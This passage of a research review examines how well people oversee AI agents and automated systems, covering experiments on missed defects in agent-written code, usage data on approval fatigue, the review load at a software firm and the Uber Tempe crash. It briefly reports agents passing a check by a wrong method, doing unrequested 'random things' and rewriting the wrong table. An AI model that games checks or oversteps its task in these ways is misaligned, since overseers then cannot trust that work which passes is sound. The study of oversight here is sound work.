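### Overseeing a coding agent with nothing else to do

*Looks Fine to Me* is much closer to present-day oversight. Its 36 participants all knew at least basic Python, and each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote the code, and the participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent about it. They could submit each piece of work only after it passed a set of automatic checks. The researchers told them in advance that these checks covered only basic functionality.

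Each participant faced each of three situations twice. In the first, the agent's code was correct. In the second, it had an obvious defect, which made the automatic checks fail and produced a comment exposing the problem. In the third, it had a silent defect, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the checks. The silent defects test an overseer best because nothing prompts her to look for them.

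The researchers measured oversight in three ways:

- Perceived oversight is how well people think they checked. After each task, participants rated their confidence in the result and the thoroughness of their checking, both from 1 to 5.
- Behavioural oversight is what people visibly did to check, such as reading the code, going back to the requirements, running extra tests or asking the agent questions.
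- Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on a task called Conflicts to 75% on one called Billing. The overall rate therefore depends as much on the defects the researchers chose as on the people looking for them, so 39% is not a general rate at which people catch agents' mistakes.

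People who missed a silent defect were almost as confident as people who fixed one. In the first round of three tasks, those who fixed a defect rated their confidence at 4.30 on average, and those who missed one rated it at 4.12. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. Of the 43 missed defects, 34 came with a confidence rating of 4 or 5. On these figures, a company that asked for a second review whenever an overseer rated her confidence at 3 or below would recheck only 9 of the 43 pieces of defective work.

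Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing the same person's work across tasks, because some people simply gave higher ratings than others. The 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. However, they gave these ratings afterwards, so finding the bug may have led them to think they had checked thoroughly.

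The clearest result concerns what people did before they missed a defect. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, so few of them simply waved the work through. The 43 misses break down as follows:

| What the participant did | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
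| Tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

The Billing task shows why a generic check can miss a bug. The agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would a sensible test with a cancelled charge. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a balance other than zero, but to think of that test, she had to consider what could go wrong with refunds in particular.

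Competing work cannot explain these misses, because the participants had one agent, one short task at a time and no release to ship. Low effort could explain at most the 29 cases in which people made generic checks or none. One participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more if the tasks had mattered. In the other 14 cases, people made checks specific to the task but still missed the defect or failed to fix it. Uninterrupted time would help overseers who check too little, but perhaps not those who make specific checks and still fail.

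Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Participants who found a defect then had to repair the code and test it again, and the study cannot separate that time from the time spent finding the defect. The difference therefore does not show that five more minutes of checking would have caught more defects.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The effect of programming skill is consistent with the finding that experts also become complacent, because expertise may help people understand what they see without making them look much more often.

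Participants also did better in the second round, fixing 51% of silent defects, up from 28% in the first. Between the rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had turned out. Afterwards they were no more likely to do extra checking, but they were better at recognising the defects. The researchers cannot tell whether feedback or practice caused the improvement, because every participant had both. If it was feedback, overseers in many workplaces may not improve in the same way, because they may never learn which failures they missed. Participants' confidence did not change, even after the feedback.

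A visible failure may sharpen people's attention, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. This would fit the idea that complacency returns after a single success, but only six people contributed to the second figure, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Across all tasks, participants did about as well after an obvious defect (40%) as before one (39%).

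The researchers also recorded eye movements, heart rate, typing and cursor movements, but few of these measures distinguished good oversight from bad. The best sign of good oversight was time spent not typing. Participants who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of the time without typing, against 43% for those who missed one, presumably because they were reading and thinking. In the theory of incentives, oversight becomes far cheaper if an employer can see who is checking, but an employer who monitored keystrokes might well reward the people who were checking less carefully.

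Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who described the pressure of other work. One said that finishing mattered more than quality when they were in a rush, and described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Several did not realise they had stopped checking until something went wrong, such as an AI system citing an article that did not exist. These recollections cannot show how much a deadline reduces detection, and the experiment did not test this because it had no group with a deadline.

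### Making people answer for their performance

If overseers check too little, an obvious remedy is to hold them accountable, which under the threshold model should make them readier to step in. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this remedy on professional pilots in simulated flights with computerised cockpits. The automation failed to report some events and gave some wrong instructions, so pilots could err by missing the events or following the instructions.

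The researchers made only some of the pilots accountable, and this had no significant effect on performance. But when they later compared the pilots by how accountable they felt, those who felt responsible for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to check it against other information, and they made fewer errors.

The finding that outside pressure failed is stronger than the finding that pilots who felt more responsible checked more, because the experimenters controlled the pressure but not the pilots' feelings. Careful pilots may both feel more responsible and check more, without either causing the other. The outside pressure may also have failed because pilots already felt so accountable that a researcher could add little. If so, accountability could still matter for an office worker who has become an overseer by switching on a coding agent.

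The effect of accountability on an AI agent's overseer depends largely on what she has to answer for. It should encourage checking if the company examines how she checked, but will discourage it if her manager asks only why the release was late. An experiment that simply compares more accountability with less will miss this difference, which is central to organisational pressure.

### Overriding a biased recommendation

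*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports a much larger experiment on whether human oversight prevents discrimination by AI systems. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mostly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose which applicant to hire or lend to in 12 pairs.

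The applicants were real people. Job applicants had earlier added up numbers for five minutes, and loan applicants had decided how much of an investment to pay back. The researchers used the results to train AI systems that predicted how each applicant would perform. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. A "fair" version ignored both. About a third of the professionals had the generic system, a third had the fair one and a third decided without AI. The researchers told people with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

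Despite the warning, professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women, while those using the fair system showed no such preference and those using the generic system discriminated against women. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair system did not reduce bias by nationality.

This happened even though people often ignored the advice. When the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. But they overrode the AI in the wrong cases, or at least not often enough in the right ones, and its bias still affected their decisions. A company that counts overrides or stops to show that its oversight works could therefore be misled, because people can disagree with a system often and still miss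 its mistakes.

Money did not make people follow the AI's advice either. The researchers paid the professionals according to how well a chosen applicant had performed, and most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. They may not have known this, because they received no feedback on their choices. Either way, they did not simply maximise their pay, as the incentive models assume. They were also not well-motivated overseers, because their pay did not reward them for preventing discrimination.

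In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals who said beforehand that they preferred men or Germans chose them more often, but these preferences had about the same influence with either AI system or with none. This gives only limited support to the paper's conclusion that people followed the generic system more when it agreed with their own preferences. A more cautious reading is that people's preferences and the system's bias both affected the outcome, and that oversight removed neither.

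The study followed up with interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, who saw themselves as representing their employer's point of view and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company's interests first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI system. Their position is close to that of the hiring manager with conflicting duties whom Sterz and colleagues describe.

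A summary by the EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that professionals "often prioritised company interests over fairness". This finding comes from interviews with thirteen volunteers rather than the large experiment. The interviews can show that some professionals have this priority and how they explain it, but not how common it is. The experiment did not include an employer, company guidelines or a superior, so it could not measure how any of them affects a decision to override.

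Choosing an applicant also differs from stopping an agent. These professionals had to make a decision in every case, with the AI's advice as one input, whereas an overseer who does nothing lets the agent carry on. People probably tend to stick with the default, and if so, pressure from an employer would affect an overseer more than someone who has to choose either way.

### Pressure not to stop

None of these experiments varied how much pressure a superior put on participants not to intervene, and none told some participants to let a system prove itself and others to step in whenever they had doubts. The instructions required the 1992 participants to focus on flying and those in *Looks Fine to Me* to use the agent and obtain a passing result. Everyone in a given experiment had the same priorities, so the results cannot show what would have happened under different ones.

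The experiments also made intervening unusually easy. In the flight simulations, a participant who spotted a malfunction pressed a key and carried on, without delaying anyone's release or having to justify the decision to a manager. The experiments therefore mostly measured whether people noticed a failure and judged it correctly. They provide very little evidence about people who notice a failure but are reluctant to act.

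The missing experiment would not be especially hard to design. Participants could watch an agent do a series of jobs, some of which go wrong, and have a button to stop it. One group would receive a message from a supervisor saying that the work is late and that the last few stops were unnecessary. Another would learn that the team wants to see what the agent can do unaided. A third would receive a neutral message. The researchers would need to include harmless jobs that look suspicious and ask participants during each job how likely they think it is to fail.

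Those two additions would help distinguish reluctance from inattention. If the supervisor's message makes people more reluctant to stop a run, they should miss more failures but also make fewer needless stops, and they should let runs continue that they consider risky. If the message only distracts them, they should miss more failures because they don't anticipate them. Counting only missed failures would not distinguish these explanations, which call for different remedies.

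This experiment would need more people than most of those above. Suppose overseers stop 50% of harmful runs after a neutral message and 35% after the supervisor's message. If each person faces one harmful run, researchers would need about 170 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Having each person oversee several runs would reduce that number, but participants would notice that the agent fails suspiciously often.

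Trust-building would be the hardest of the three pressures to reproduce, because people hold back so they can learn what the agent can do unaided and use that knowledge later. A participant who will never see the agent again has no reason to find out. To give participants a reason, an experiment would have to run over several days, let them decide at the end how much freedom to give the agent, and pay them according to how it then performs.

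## Observation and surveys of people who supervise agents at work

Experimenters plant the failures, so they know which ones each participant missed. Researchers studying real workplaces have no list of the agent's failures to check against. Interviews, usage logs and surveys can show how people oversee agents when they have deadlines and colleagues to answer to, but it's much harder to tell from them whether the oversight was good.

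### How experienced developers oversee agents

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, who explained in their own words what oversight meant to them. Of these, 16 used agents several times a week or more, and 13 had been programming for at least seven years. They described four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, co-planning (agreeing on a plan with the agent and splitting the job into small tasks), monitoring agents in real time, and reviewing the finished work. The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after a run, so the categories partly reflect the questions.

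Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that these developers rarely monitored agents in real time because they had planned the work as small tasks. An agent finishes a small task quickly, so the developer can wait for the result. This seems a sensible way to avoid having to watch, but it only works while the tasks stay small and a mistake does no harm before the review.

Developers who noticed trouble during a run often relied on rough cues, such as an agent taking unusually long. One said that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent would start doing "random things" nobody had asked for. Watching the time would not have helped the engineer at the payments company, because an agent can rewrite the wrong table without taking longer than usual.

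Correcting an agent partway through was also unreliable. One developer found that redirecting an agent didn't get it back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. In the threshold model, this makes a needless stop worse, because the overseer loses the whole run. She then has a reason to wait for the finished result even without pressure from a manager.

How closely developers reviewed the agent's code depended on what it was for. They were much more relaxed about prototypes, but one checked additions to an existing codebase more strictly than if a person had written them. Another reviewed and approved every line, because colleagues would later make decisions that relied on the developer knowing exactly how the code worked. So organisational pressure can also encourage oversight, if colleagues ask how the code works and not just when it will be ready.

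Developers took four shortcuts to get through the reviewing. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed outputs and summaries for anything odd. When they didn't know the subject, they tended to trust the agent. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that "they looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident if the agents agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

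Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. One developer said that checking every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast", which sounds like both competing tasks and production pressure. The researchers did not check the developers' accounts against the code they had approved, so the interviews can't show how often the shortcuts let a defect through.

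The sample was also unusual. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and developers elsewhere were often wary of taking part because of confidentiality agreements. Most participants worked for companies with generous AI budgets. Some of those at Microsoft may have been reluctant to tell a researcher from their own company that they shipped code they hadn't read.

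### A correct answer from the wrong method

A case from Passi and Singh's fieldwork, which the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, shows how the shortcut of trusting a passing test can fail. They observed a computational biology laboratory where a team tests how well agents do routine scientific work. The team sets the agents tasks and examines the outputs and logs afterwards, instead of watching the agents live.

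In one task, the agent had to use data from a video of fruit flies to compare their speed with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory's normal method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. The agent instead used a single fly with a lot of data to represent all of them. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed.

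The team found the problem only when it reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The same method could easily have produced a wrong answer with another group of flies.

Reviewing the agent's method was the team's job, and no release was waiting on it. A busy developer who saw a passing result would probably have moved on. The case can't show how common such errors are, since Passi and Singh chose it to illustrate a problem. But it suggests that an overseer who checks only results can see many successes and still have little basis for predicting how the agent will do next time.

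### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Usage data cover far more people than interviews can. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks by default for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts and develop approval fatigue over time. The acceptance rate alone doesn't prove fatigue, because careful users would also accept 93% of the prompts if 93% of the proposed actions were fine. Distinguishing fatigue from careful review would require checking whether the actions users refuse are the ones they should refuse.

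Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how users' habits differ with experience. A turn here lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts it.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions of experience) | Over 40% (about 750 sessions) |
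| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |

These figures could mean that people become complacent as they get used to the agent. Anthropic interprets them more favourably, as a sign that people stop approving every step and instead watch for trouble and intervene selectively. The technology news site The Decoder was more sceptical, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The intervention rate nearly doubles with experience, but experienced users still leave about 91% of turns alone.

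The rise in interruptions makes it unlikely that experienced users as a group simply stop paying attention. But it is weaker evidence of good oversight than it looks, partly because people interrupt agents for many reasons. Anthropic's own model classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). At least another 36% had little to do with catching mistakes: the agent was slow or doing too much (17%), or the user had enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step personally (7%) or had changed the requirements (5%).

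Interruptions may also partly replace refusals. Refusing an approval prompt is also an intervention, and auto-approval removes that opportunity. If a turn contained three prompts on average and users refused 7% of them, about 20% of turns would include a refusal. If another 20% of sessions then moved to auto-approval, refusals would disappear from about 4% of all turns, which is as large as the rise in interruptions. The total amount of intervention might not have changed. The three prompts per turn are invented, and the calculation assumes that refusals don't already count as interruptions, but it shows why the interruption rate alone isn't enough to tell whether total intervention has changed.

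The increases may also come from different people. Anthropic reports the two trends separately, so users who still approve each action may account for many of the extra interruptions. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day, because the data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026. Such heavy users may have been keener on auto-approval from the start. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each step.

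Data on outcomes could show which reading is right, since both are consistent with the same interruption rate. Suppose 60 of every 1,000 turns are going wrong in a way the user could stop, and experienced users interrupt 90 turns, or 9%. They might catch 50 of the 60, or they might catch only 10 and make the other 80 interruptions because a run was slow or they had changed their minds.

To find out whether experienced users intervene selectively or have become complacent, independent reviewers would have to examine a random sample of turns, including uninterrupted ones, and judge which needed stopping and when. They could then compare new and experienced users on similar tasks. Selective users should catch at least as large a share of the failures as new users do, with fewer needless stops, while complacent users should catch a smaller share, especially when they have other work to do. Anthropic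 says privacy constraints prevent it from inspecting users' data by hand, so such a study would probably need volunteers or a company's own staff.

The closest thing to outcome data comes from Anthropic's employees. Between August and December 2025, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with people intervening less because they have less need to. But the agent was improving during those months, and Anthropic used its own model to judge which tasks had succeeded. An agent can also succeed at a task but do something harmful along the way.

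Anthropic's data on other companies' agents is less reassuring. People had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when they had none. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each step is less practical, but mistakes in these tasks are presumably also the hardest to spot afterwards.

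Anthropic earns money when people use its agents, and it argues that people give agents less autonomy than the agents could handle. It published the main objections to its favourable interpretation alongside the data, but outsiders can't check the underlying sessions.

### Twice the work for each reviewer

The fullest evidence on how management demands for more output affect staff comes from a single company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before somebody merges it into the product.

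Developers roughly reached the target in the tenth month, when the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times because the number of active developers also rose. But the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Combining these percentages with the growth in volume gives a rough idea of the numbers involved:

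| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person reviewed without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that went through without any human review rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. One would expect this if people can carefully review only a limited number of changes and quickly approve the rest. But a reviewer may also read a change carefully and approve it without comment, and the records don't include how long anyone spent reading.

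Some of this resulted from the company's own decisions. Late in the period, it began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. When a manager decides that no person needs to review a change, oversight is reduced even if every overseer does their job.

The reviewers also don't seem to have been especially trusting of AI. When He and colleagues compared similar-sized changes by the same author in the same month, those with the company's AI label were about as likely as others to get a human review. The labelled changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. Review became thinner for changes with and without the label, so workload seems to explain the decline better than misplaced confidence in AI.

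It is harder to tell whether the target itself had this effect, because everyone in the company faced it and there is no comparison group. Output barely changed when the officer announced the target, and rose mainly as individual developers began using AI and then used it more. However, the target rewarded merged changes, so a reviewer who held one up would have delayed a colleague's progress towards it.

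He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality despite the thinner review. Developers still merged most pull requests, although the rate gradually fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-labelled change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the codebase.

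This is decent evidence against a flood of obviously broken code, but it doesn't show that review remained sound, because staff can only revert defects they notice. If they pay less attention, more defects can get through while the revert rate stays flat. Suppose 2% of changes are defective and staff notice and revert half of them. Reverts then make up about 1% of all changes. If the share of defective changes doubles to 4% but staff notice and revert only a quarter of them, the figure is still about 1%.

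Developers may also repair a defect with a new change instead of reverting the old one. He and colleagues estimate that, at the usage levels of April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They lacked the records to tell whether these fixes were for old defects or for new ones in AI-written code. Some defects, such as code that nobody understands well enough to change safely, may not cause trouble until after the study period. On the other hand, automated reviewers may have caught some defects in code that people no longer checked.

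The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new codebases, so other firms may have had a different experience. Studies of code repositories elsewhere have mixed results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations involved in AI. People typically reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for most of it.

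The same study found that human review fell below 30% for "fleet operators", presumably developers who run many agents at once, though it fell only to 40% in repositories that were active throughout. Fleet operators' review rate had been only about 50% in early 2024, before any detectable AI use, compared with about 80% generally. People used to working without review may therefore have been the quickest to adopt large numbers of agents.

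*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made with AI in open-source projects closed without an explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents studied drew more comments on average than human ones, even though developers merged agents' work faster. People may give agents smaller and better-defined jobs, so faster merging isn't necessarily careless.

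### Surveys of strain and pressure to use AI

Surveys can show how the work feels to the people doing it, which records of reviews don't. The best-known is a 2026 study of "brain fry" by researchers at Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that they surveyed 1,488 full-time workers in the United States. Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced mental fatigue from "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools" beyond their cognitive capacity.

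The 14% is hard to interpret because of how the question was worded. The researchers asked whether people had ever felt this way, so one afternoon of fatigue counts the same as a year of it. They also asked about using AI and overseeing it together, and respondents had to judge both that their use was excessive and that it had caused the fatigue. The figure therefore doesn't show how many overseers are too tired to do the job.

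Oversight was the most mentally taxing way of working with AI, according to a summary by the CHRO Association, a body for heads of human resources. Work that required a lot of oversight took up to 14% more mental effort, and was associated with 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Marketing staff reported the most brain fry and software developers came fourth, so the strain isn't confined to people who run coding agents.

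The survey compared different people at one point in time, and those who oversee many agents may have had more demanding jobs to begin with. Axios reports that the workers most at risk were early adopters who used several tools or oversaw several agents. Even if oversight causes fatigue, the survey can't show how many failures tired overseers miss.

BCG also sells advice to companies on how to adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in persuading them that AI is worth adopting and that they need help to do it well. A catchy name for a new problem is also good publicity. The findings may still be right, but these incentives are a reason to want an independent survey with narrower questions.

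An eight-month ethnographic study of 200 employees by Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye found that AI intensified work rather than making it easier, according to a consultancy's commentary in Fortune (2026). If so, an employer can't assume that people will spend the time AI saves them on checking its work.

Employers' demands may add to the load. Axios reports that more employers are making AI use mandatory and that some measure it in performance reviews, but it doesn't say how many. He et al. mention two prominent examples. Shopify, an e-commerce company, made effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools.

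A demand to use AI also isn't the same as pressure not to stop an agent. An employee could meet the demand by running agents and stopping them whenever she had doubts. But if her employer measures how much work her agents finish, each stop counts against her, much as a needless stop does in the threshold model. A useful survey would ask people how often they had let an agent continue because stopping it would have hurt their results.

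### Decisions not to intervene

Even a detailed usage log would show only that the engineer at the payments company had auto-approval on and didn't interrupt the agent. Someone who never looked would leave the same record as someone who checked carefully and concluded that the agent was working on the test copy.

This makes missed failures hard to count and even harder to explain. A company could estimate how many there are by auditing a random sample of the runs that nobody stopped. If it checked 200 out of 2,000 such runs and found 4 in which an overseer should have stepped in, its best estimate for all 2,000 would be 40, but the true number could plausibly be from about 10 to 100. The audit still wouldn't show why the overseers didn't step in.

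To learn why overseers didn't intervene, someone would have to ask them, preferably soon after the run and before they knew how it had ended. Otherwise, an overseer who had a vague doubt may remember it as a clear warning if the run failed, and forget it if the run went well. Overseers also have good reason to keep quiet if their managers can read their answers. Investigators tend to reconstruct such decisions in detail only after serious harm, when they have recordings, messages and witnesses.

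## Case reports: test drivers of self-driving cars

Companies developing self-driving cars usually put a person behind the wheel during tests to watch the road and take over when the software makes a mistake. The job closely resembles overseeing an AI agent, because the software does nearly all the work and the driver is needed mainly in the few moments when it fails. Test cars also carry cameras and record every use of the controls, so after a crash investigators can often establish where the driver was looking and when she reacted. A coding agent's usage log would not show this about the person overseeing it.

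### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car was driving itself at about 44 mph, and Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. It also discarded its record of her movements each time it reclassified her, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

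| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Is looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, but not in its path | Is looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Is looking down |
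| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

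The operator had spent 34% of the time the car was moving, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier, lasted 26.5 seconds, in which a car at 45 mph covers about a third of a mile. Her phone was out of the camera's view, but streaming records showed that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that her own phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no input for the last 19 minutes.

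The NTSB called the driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, so she had plenty of opportunity to get used to the car driving without her help. But one case can't show that she looked away because of the car's good record, since some people would watch television during any dull job.

The case also differs from the flight simulations, in which the experimenters gave people other work. This operator chose to watch the show, so taking other work away from overseers may not be enough if the remaining work is so uneventful that they find something else to do.

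According to a personal blog post, *I get and review Tesla FSD -- and give it an F*, Uber's cars needed about one intervention every 13 miles at the time, or almost one per lap of the 11-mile test route. If the figure is right, the driver had regular reminders that the software could fail. This would fit the 1992 flight experiment, in which people monitored a routine that often failed about as poorly as one that rarely failed.

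The kind of reminder may also matter. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted the operator that it was about to stop driving itself, and she took control three seconds later. Overseers who usually get such a warning may come to expect one whenever they have to act.

### How much depended on the operator

The software could brake by itself, but Uber had limited when it would. If avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software first suppressed braking for one second, because Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the software rechecked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but the car did not warn her that the second had begun. If it was then too late to prevent the crash within the software's braking limit, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently rather than braking hard to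 soften the impact.

Like an overseer, the engineers had to weigh needless stops against missed failures. They accepted that the software would miss more failures because they expected the operator to catch them. That can be reasonable if the operator is dependable or there is another safeguard. But Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during self-driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

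According to a footnote in the NTSB report, Uber also expected its operators to step in only when a collision was truly imminent, not merely because the software had made an error or misclassified something. Operators evidently took over earlier at times, because the tablet had a button for recording takeovers in situations that weren't hazardous. But an attentive operator who followed the expectation strictly would have used some of her two to four seconds to make sure that a collision was coming. The expectation resembles trust-building, although the NTSB does not give Uber's reason for it.

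Until the autumn of 2017, each of Uber's test cars carried two people. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more test cars. The remaining operator had to watch the road and the software, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and look away now and then to tap the tablet.

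The NTSB concluded that the change made the job more demanding. The tablet does not seem to have contributed to this crash, since she was not using it. Losing the second person probably mattered more. A colleague might have seen Herzberg in time, and she might have been less willing to watch television beside someone whose job was to record the drive.

A colleague in the car could also have reported her. Uber had a camera pointing at each operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after somebody had reported a possible violation. Reports were much less likely with only one person in each car. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rules. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. She had received a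 performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

Uber could have used its cameras to check which operators were paying attention, but it hardly did. In theory, such checks make good oversight much easier to achieve. Uber banned phone use and could dismiss operators for it, but even a severe penalty is a weak deterrent if operators expect nobody to look.

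After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car. It also installed a camera system that detects when the driver looks away for several seconds, sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor. The NTSB welcomed these changes but did not measure how much they improved attention.

### Probable cause, contributing causes and blame

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software, because her phone distracted her. It listed three contributing failures by Uber:

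- inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- ineffective oversight of the operators
- a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency

The NTSB attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also found that Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing contributed to the crash. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* adds that a committee set up to oversee self-driving vehicles in Arizona had met only twice.

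The NTSB does not assign fault or liability, so its finding of probable cause is not a verdict that the operator was mostly to blame. All six of its recommendations were addressed to organisations: two to the federal road-safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle administrators and one to Uber. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent the next crash, because another operator in the same position might well have behaved the same way.

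Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but in 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

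The term describes the legal outcome in Tempe quite well, because the only person convicted was the operator at the wheel. It fits her actual control less well, because she could have braked at any time, had a clear view of the road, and was breaking a rule she knew. Under the conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues, she had causal power and could have had epistemic access by looking up. It is harder to say whether she had self-control in their sense, because the job was so uneventful. It seems fair to hold her responsible for watching a show and Uber responsible for relying so heavily on one person it barely supervised.

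### Tesla's Project Rodeo

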